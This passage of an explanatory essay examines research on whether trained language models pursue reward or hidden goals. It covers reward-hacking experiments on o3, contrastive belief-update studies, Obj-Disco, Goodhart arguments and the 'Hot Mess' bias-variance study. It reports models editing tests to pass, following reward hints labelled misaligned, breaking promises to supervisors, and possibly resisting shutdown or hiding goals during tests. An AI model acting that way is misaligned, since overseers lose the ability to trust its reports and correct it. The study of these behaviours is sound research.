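Kwon and colleagues studied only the simplest setup, in which the model sees the raw attempts and rewards. Their result still means that improvement over successive attempts is weak evidence that a model is pursuing reward. The evidence is clearer for the bandit network, which failed without the reward.

### Whether training favors policies that aim at reward

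Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave a more direct reason to expect reward-seeking in his comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the first approach over time. Unlike the simple selection argument, his argument gives a reason why a policy that aims at reward would outperform its competitors.

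The effect of training depends on how much more reward one approach earns than another. Suppose a policy can either do the task or do whatever it predicts will earn reward. The two approaches earn the same except in 2% of episodes, where the grader makes a mistake that only the reward-directed approach exploits. Doing the task then earns 0.98 on average, and the reward-directed approach earns 1. If the policy starts with a 1% chance of taking the reward-directed approach, and training uses the same update as in the bandit, that chance reaches 50% after about 54,000 steps. If the grader never makes mistakes, the two approaches earn the same and training favors neither. Real training is noisier and isn't a choice between two ready-made approaches, but the example shows how a small, consistent difference in reward can add up.

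Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that an agent may never discover the difference between completing the task and getting reward. Early in training, the two may almost always go together, and the agent may come to want to complete the task. If it then understands its situation well enough, it could avoid the actions that would teach it to want reward instead. Christiano answered that this would require reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Byrnes's scenario is more plausible when mismatches are rare and easy to avoid than when small grading errors occur throughout training.

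Even if Christiano is right, "the policy aims at reward" could describe several different aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes between an AI that wants high reward for the whole episode, one that wants a high return for its current action, and one that wants developers to deploy it, with or without high reward. If there is only one reward, at the end of the episode, and no discounting, the first two aims lead to the same behavior. They can differ if rewards arrive at several times. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that maximizes the return for its current action would take a reward of 1 now over 1.05 at the next step, which counts as only 0.945, while an agent that maximizes the undiscounted total would wait.

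Turner has since come to consider reward optimization in language models more likely than he once did. In 2022, he argued that agents would not be thinking about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce those thoughts. But language models are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. In December 2025, he withdrew that argument, although he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce reward optimization spontaneously.

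### What reward hacking shows

Language models often exploit flaws in how developers score them, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers to specific tests instead of solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, and many take it as evidence that the models are trying to maximize reward.

In December 2025, Turner argued that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring output, as in the example with the tests. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward signal as an end in itself, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Turner says that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could modify its own reward function and did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

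A policy could learn to game tests simply because training reinforced that behavior, so reward hacking alone doesn't show that reward is the policy's goal. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" is only somewhat better evidence. It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a stereotype from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Commenters objected that the distinction is hard to apply. In one case, a developer told a model to minimize the time a function took, and the model rewrote the timer to report zero. This looks like tampering with the reward, although another commenter argued that the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera would. Commenters also objected that some models seem to have the goal of "solving the task" in a sense closer to passing the grader's checks than to doing what the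 user intended. Such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer, even if it would never touch the reward signal.

An experiment with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gives more direct evidence that reward matters to the model. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, while a separate hint indicates that the other kind will earn reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3. It did not do so when the hint described the number as a cost or a loss, so it was not just copying whatever stood out. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

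The hint was only text, and no optimizer used the number it mentioned. The experiment therefore tests how the model responds to information about reward. In the discussion, one commenter argued that a model hiding some longer-term aim would avoid such an obvious hack because it could expose that aim. Another replied that a model might reasonably expect developers to respond too mildly for exposure to matter. The experiment can't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

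### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

If the grader rewards what developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to please the developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

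They trained the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as facts. If the prompt had stated the preferences instead, the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model could not simply imitate one.

Changing only the belief about the grader would be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is

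$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers } f,\ D \text{ prefers not-}f) - \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers not-}f,\ D \text{ prefers } f),$$

where rate_f is how often the model's output has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The main features were neutral choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. To combine features, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, so a change from 50% to 60% counts about the same as a change from 98% to 98.7%.

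The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader.

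They then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap against each of the three other authorities grew during training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

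Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing tasks and leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
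|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led the model to give up on the task to keep its promise. This resembles Turner's test, in which an agent chooses reward over completing the task, although the model did not try to alter the reward signal. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises. That can't fully explain the difference between the late checkpoint's two rates, because both sets discussed honesty.

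Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On one coding-style feature, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points after similar training and 2 before. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) stress that cheating and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

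The study has several limits:

- The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks.
- Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.
- The models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks, so a small gap might mean that the method failed.
- Future models might recognize that someone has planted the beliefs.
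- The measure doesn't distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else.

These are still findings about trained policies, because the experiment changes something inside the policy and observes the effect. They don't show that the policy searches, or that it stores "please the grader" as a separate criterion, since a large enough lookup table could also have a grader gap. The results also count against inferring the goal from the training method alone. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoints were trained with reinforcement learning, but the gap on the honesty task was 16 points for the early one and 78 for the late one.

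### Inferring objectives from training checkpoints

A different approach starts from how a model's outputs change during training. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) describe their method, Obj-Disco, as discovering the objectives a model has learned. It needs a series of checkpoints and access to the reward signal that trained them.

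Obj-Disco shows a language model how answers to the same prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and asks for a plain description of the trend, such as "increase response length." Other language models then score answers on each proposed objective. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and r₁ to r_k are the scores on k objectives, the aim is to find a simple function C such that

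$$r(x, y) \approx C\big(r_1(x, y), \dots, r_k(x, y)\big).$$

The method adds one objective at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the average squared error over answers from all the checkpoints. It finds the next candidate by looking at prompts where the current objectives predict the reward worst. It keeps an objective only if language-model judges can score it consistently from its description and the scores follow a regular trend during training.

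To test the discovered objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on them and compared how much of the original reward it earned with how much the original policy earned. With Obj-Disco's objectives, the new policy consistently earned more than 90% as much. They also applied Obj-Disco to a reward model for helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, it found an objective that a language-model judge flagged as misaligned, such as greater permissiveness in discussing illegal acts. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives turned up a flagged objective in 44.1% of trials, and simply asking a language model to propose objectives never did.

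These findings are mainly about the training level. The equation fits the reward, and the 90% figure means the discovered objectives can replace the original reward in training with little loss. This is useful to developers, who may not know what a complicated reward model encourages. But the fit doesn't show whether the trained policy represents any of these objectives. The method would find the same objectives for all three of the five-cell policies. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" would also fit equally well, and a policy trained on either would earn 100% of the original reward.

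In a user study, Chen and colleagues asked people which of four models gave the answer most similar to the original model's. Participants chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best and 25% expected by chance. The study compared only the policies' behavior, and the resemblance was modest.

The method could also miss changes in behavior that the reward doesn't explain. When the Qwen model was trained with coin-flip rewards, no objective could predict them, so a method that fits the reward would have no basis for listing "write more code", even though writing more code was one of the clearest changes in the policy.

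## Taking error terms for wrong goals or failed search

A policy's errors can also seem to be evidence about its goals. A network that falls short of its training objective might have a different goal, and one whose mistakes change from one run to the next might have no goal. Two papers draw conclusions like these from standard ways of dividing error, one into approximation, estimation and optimization error, and the other into bias and variance.

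### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Many people assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. In terms of expected loss, it means that the returned function f̃ does as well as any function could:

$$R(\tilde f) = \min_{f} R(f).$$

The minimum is over all functions, including those the network can't represent, so the assumption holds exactly when the excess risk is zero. Maier and colleagues argue against it, and draw a conclusion about AI safety, in six steps:

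1. Approximation, estimation and optimization error are never negative, and the assumption holds only if all three are zero.
2. In practice none of them is zero, because networks and samples are finite and optimizers stop early.
3. A trained model therefore almost surely misses its objective, even if developers specified it perfectly.
4. Developers can't specify it perfectly, so the objective is only a proxy for what they want.
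5. Optimizing a flawed proxy hard enough can make the result worse by the developers' own standard, a problem known as Goodhart's law.
6. In general-purpose AI systems that act as agents, this failure would lead to loss of control, so there should be a limit on how far developers optimize them.

Step 1 is wrong about optimization error, which can be negative, as it was at one stopping point in the example of fitting a line to a curve. The other two terms can't be negative, because each compares a function with the best one in a set that contains it.

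The assumption can also hold when some of the terms are not zero. Suppose the correct output is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a network predicts a single number w. Its expected squared error is (w − 1)² + 1, so the best prediction is 1. The only training case has an output of 2, so the sample loss is (w − 2)². One step of gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 0.25 reaches w = 1. The approximation error is 0, the estimation error is 1 and the optimization error is −1. They add up to zero, so the network satisfies its objective.

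A positive approximation error rules out the assumption, because no function the network can represent then reaches the lowest expected loss. Estimation and optimization error can cancel, but they would usually cancel exactly only by coincidence. Step 3 is therefore still plausible for large models on complex tasks. But it is a weak claim, because a model fails the assumption whether its excess risk is large or one part in a billion.

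### From a shortfall to a goal

Maier and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call the gap in step 3 "inner misalignment", and cite Hubinger and colleagues for the term. Hubinger and colleagues meant something narrower, a mismatch between the objective inside a mesa-optimizer and the training objective. Such a mismatch is possible only if the network has an objective inside it, but excess risk doesn't require one. An image classifier that mistakes a few cats for dogs has a positive excess risk, even though it has no objective to mislabel cats.

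A policy can also fall short while pursuing exactly the right goal. Suppose the coin planner from the five-cell row checks only four of its sixteen sequences, chosen at random, and carries out the best of them. With the coin in cell 5, ten of the sixteen sequences miss it. The chance that all four are among those ten is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7}{16 \cdot 15 \cdot 14 \cdot 13} \approx 0.115.$$

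Its excess risk is therefore 0.115, even though its only criterion is touching the coin. The right-end planner that checks all sixteen sequences has a different goal and an excess risk of zero.

Maier and colleagues single out estimation error because a finite sample changes the objective that the optimizer minimizes. Their example is a classifier that learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails on insects photographed against other backgrounds. The example gives good reason to expect unintended behavior in new situations, but relying on foliage is a habit of classification, and a policy can acquire such habits without having any goal.

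The argument from Goodhart's law doesn't depend on the policy's goals either. Let M be a model's score on the proxy and G its value by the developers' standard. Maier and colleagues rely on recent theorems about how G changes as training selects for ever higher M. The change depends largely on whether extreme values are more common in G or in the discrepancy M − G.

For example, suppose G follows a standard normal distribution across candidate models. In 99% of models M equals G, but a random 1% have a flaw that adds 100 to M. Among the top 2% of models by M, the average G is 1.33. The top 1% are the models with the flaw, so their average G is 0, the same as for all models. If the discrepancy were instead an independent standard normal variable, moving from the top 2% to the top 1% would raise the average G from 1.71 to 1.88.

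Each model in this example is just a pair of numbers, so the harm from selecting too hard can't be due to the models' goals. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves out so much. They say that nobody can measure the relevant distributions, so this is a conjecture.

Only step 6 requires something to be true of the policy itself. Maier and colleagues make it conditional on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. They support this partly by arguing that behavior that keeps a system running and hard to modify can earn a higher training score. Training could therefore favor a policy that resists shutdown out of habit. But they also describe the system as protecting "its misaligned goal" and say that the goal it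 pursues differs from what the developers intended. Those statements need evidence that the system has a goal, which the three error terms don't provide.

Their proposed remedy, stopping optimization early or limiting the model's capacity, is also hard to reconcile with reading the error terms as inner misalignment. It would tend to increase optimization error or approximation error, so if those errors were evidence of a wrong goal, the remedy would make the goal worse. It makes sense only because a model that optimizes a flawed proxy less thoroughly can be better by the developers' standard.

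### Bias and variance across runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They try to answer this by asking models the same questions many times. For each question i, they divide the error into two parts, and they define incoherence as the share of the total that is variance:

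$$\text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. For multiple-choice questions, the main version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If y is the correct answer, f the probabilities the model gives in one run, and f̄ a (geometric) average of f over runs, then

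$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cross-entropy}(y, f)] = \underbrace{D(y \,\|\, \bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(\bar f \,\|\, f)]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

They found similar patterns with the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were current in the summer of 2025, and the open-weight Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The main benchmarks were:

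| Benchmark | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | 30 per question, 3 with each of 10 sets of example questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing 500 real software issues, with unit tests as the check | 30 per issue |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions related to AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected | 30 per question |

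On SWE-bench, a model's incoherence on a single unit test equals its pass rate. If its code passes with probability q, its average error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its incoherence is q. For an issue with several tests, incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass in another run.

Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took on all of these benchmarks. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

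The effect of model size was mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not.

The study also reports a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank the entities that the first group considered more intelligent as less coherent, though this result reflects the impressions of only eleven people.

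Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Runs of one model and retrained models

In textbooks, bias and variance describe a training procedure. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, defines variance as how much a learner's predictions vary when it trains on different samples. Hägele and colleagues say explicitly that their approach differs. They keep one trained model fixed and vary the example questions in the prompt and the random sampling of the model's output.

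Even the textbook versions don't correspond to approximation and estimation error, although people often treat them as the same. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, work out the exact relationship for a family of losses that includes squared error. Write f̄ now for the average prediction of networks trained on different samples, f_F for the best function in the class and f_n for the sample minimizer. Then

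$$\text{bias}^2 = \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\bar f) - R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation bias}},$$

$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f) - R(f_n)]}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_n) - R(\bar f)]}_{\text{estimation variance}}.$$

Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. Its contribution to bias, called the estimation bias, can be negative, because the average of several networks may be a function no single network in the class can represent. In one of Brown and Ali's experiments with decision trees, the bias fell to zero as the trees got deeper, even though the approximation error was still positive.

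A variant of the earlier example, in which the correct output is 0 or 2 with equal probability, shows this. Suppose the network can predict only 0 or 2. Either prediction has an expected loss of 2, while the ideal prediction of 1 has a loss of 1, so the approximation error is 1. A network that minimizes its loss on a single training case predicts that case's output. Half of all retrained networks therefore predict 0 and half predict 2. Their average is 1, which is the ideal prediction, so the squared bias is zero and the variance is 1.

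One of these networks always predicts 2, so over many runs its variance is zero and its squared bias is 1. The same excess risk is all variance when measured over retrainings and all bias when measured over runs. We therefore can't use a high variance in Hägele and colleagues' sense to work out how much of a model's error is due to its architecture, training sample or optimizer.

Developers can also change variance over runs without changing the network. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 80% of a model's error, averaging 32 answers would cut that share to about 11% without changing the model's goals. The share is still useful to know, because averaging can fix only the errors due to variance.

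### Goals that bias and variance can't distinguish

The five-cell row shows why neither part of the error identifies a goal. Count reaching the coin as 1 and missing it as 0, so that the target is always 1:

| Policy | Its own criterion | Coin | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of "go right" entries | None | Cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-end planner that checks all sixteen sequences | Right end | Cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
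| Coin planner that checks four at random | Coin | Cell 5 | 0.013 | 0.102 | 0.885 |
| Right-end planner that checks four at random | Right end | Cell 5 | 0.013 | 0.102 | 0.885 |

The table is an amortized policy with no goal. It fails the same way every time because its stored answers don't suit the new situation. Similarly, a language model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question could have learned a common misconception. The two planners that check four random sequences have high variance, but their goals never change.

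Hägele and colleagues describe variance in two ways. In their conclusion, they say that inconsistent failures don't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. When they introduce an experiment on optimizers, they contrast pursuing the wrong goal with pursuing the right one ineffectively. In a blog post about the study, they illustrate an industrial accident with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so it has a goal but fails to carry it out. Neither description covers the right-end planner with a random search, which pursues the wrong goal unreliably.

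A more modest way to defend the study is to treat variance as evidence about goals, without defining one by the other. A capable planner with a fixed wrong goal should usually choose the same action each time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures in a capable model are therefore some evidence that it is not such a planner. The CoinRun agents fit this reasoning, since they ran past the coin in much the same way across levels.

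But this evidence is weak when the task has little to do with the suspected goal. A model with a hidden goal of gaining resources would have no particular reason to give consistent wrong answers about chemistry. It might also behave perfectly whenever it expected a test. Critics raised this possibility, and a member of the team replied that deception would show up as bias because a deceptive model consistently brings about an unintended outcome. That is true only if the outcome occurs while someone is measuring it, because a model that passes every test has no measured error to divide into bias and variance.

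### The two parts of bias

Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing bias further:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The mesa part is the average difference between the model's behavior and the training objective. The specification part is the difference between that objective and what the designers want. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car want it to go 50 km/h on a road, the reward is highest at 60, and the car averages 55. The specification part is +10, the mesa part is −5, and the total bias is +5.

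The name "mesa" suggests an inner objective, but the definition needs only average behavior. The car could be following a stored table of speeds.

The two parts can have opposite signs, so reducing one can increase the total. If further training brings the car to exactly 60, the mesa part disappears and the squared bias rises from 25 to 100. Maier and colleagues warn about this situation, in which better optimization of a flawed objective makes the result worse.

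Hägele and colleagues expect variance and the mesa part to approach zero as models become more capable. The specification part would then dominate in settings with a badly chosen objective. This is one reason they recommend more research on reward hacking and misspecified goals. They believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, so the experiments don't test this prediction.

### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

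One experiment was meant to test directly whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to optimize reliably. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an optimizer that minimizes the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - b)^\top A\,(x - b).$$

Here x is a list of four numbers, b is the point where f is lowest, and A is a random matrix that determines how steeply f rises in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, so the curvature is 50 times as great in the steepest direction as in the shallowest.

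A hand-written optimizer took steps of length 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. It produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, from random starting points around the minimum. Transformers with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, with all numbers written as digits.

In the test, each transformer started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 consecutive steps from each. The researchers calculated bias from the distance between the average endpoint and the minimum, and variance from the spread of the endpoints. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

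However, variance means something different here than it does on the benchmarks. The transformers always chose the most likely digit, so a given starting point always led to the same endpoint. The variance is therefore across starting points. If each starting point counted as a separate question, as in the benchmarks, the variance would be zero and all of the error would be bias.

Averaging over starting points can also hide a consistent error. Suppose x is a single number, the minimum is at 0, and a model always stops a distance of 1 too early. It ends at −1 when it starts on the left and at 1 when it starts on the right. With equal numbers of starts on each side, the average endpoint is 0, so the bias is 0 and the incoherence is 1, although the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that never moved would also have no bias if its starting points were evenly spread around the minimum.

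Low bias alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the objective. The paths are better evidence, because in an example with one starting point, the larger transformers followed the original optimizer's path for longer.

Critics similarly objected that the smaller transformers ended up far from the minimum because they were bad at copying the optimizer, which is no reason to think they were aiming for somewhere else. A member of the team replied that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability could cause. This usage is consistent, but it means that bias can no longer be equated with pursuing a wrong goal.

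Hägele and colleagues compare the experiment to training a mesa-optimizer, but the results don't establish how the transformers calculate each step. The transformers receive only the current position, without A, b or the value of f. A transformer might have learned a representation of f and use it to calculate the slope. Or it might have learned which step to take in each region, as an amortized policy would. Either method could produce the same endpoints, with the same bias and variance.

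### The dispute over "incoherence"

Much of the criticism was about the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent has conflicting aims or undermines its own plans. Under the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, as the team acknowledged. A model that picks at random among four options has an incoherence of only 0.5 by the Brier score, because its average answer is also wrong.

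Critics also pointed out that good strategies can involve randomness. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each move with equal probability, but a measure of consistency would count the varied moves as scatter.

Another objection was that incoherence is only a proportion, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever make a mistake. The team replied that the measure is meant to describe the type of error, not its frequency. They added that such a model would be safer than one whose errors came mostly from bias, because its misbehavior would not be consistent across copies or over time.

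One member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion, because "coherence" can also mean making few errors, or making consistent errors within a single transcript. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised the blog post and the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also say their method needs well-defined correct answers, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

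Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that high variance still doesn't justify the term. Kinne is mainly concerned about a model that stays consistent while its answers gradually drift away from reality, and has a commercial interest in a method for detecting such drift. The objection is partly mistaken, because the bias term is calculated by comparing answers with the correct ones and would reveal drift on questions with known answers. The objection is fair for uses where nobody has a reliable answer to compare with.

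Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that almost no dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule) optimize a fixed loss, so making a language model do so takes considerable effort. Critics replied that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, and training achieves that. A member of the team agreed that the same is true of almost every interesting property. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that reliable optimization is harder to train than anything else.

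The finding that incoherence increases with reasoning length held up best, but its explanation is disputed. Harder tasks lead to more mistakes, which one critic thought made the finding obvious, but mistakes can be consistent. If every unit test on SWE-bench had the same pass rate, incoherence would equal that rate and fall as the tasks got harder. The finding is informative because it means that failures on longer tasks were more often ones the model would have avoided in another run.

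A better objection is that the question itself may be why longer runs disagree more than shorter runs on the same question, even if longer reasoning doesn't make the model less consistent. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can support. The comparison can't rule this out, because the researchers did not choose how long each run would be. When they raised the limit on reasoning through the models' settings, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.
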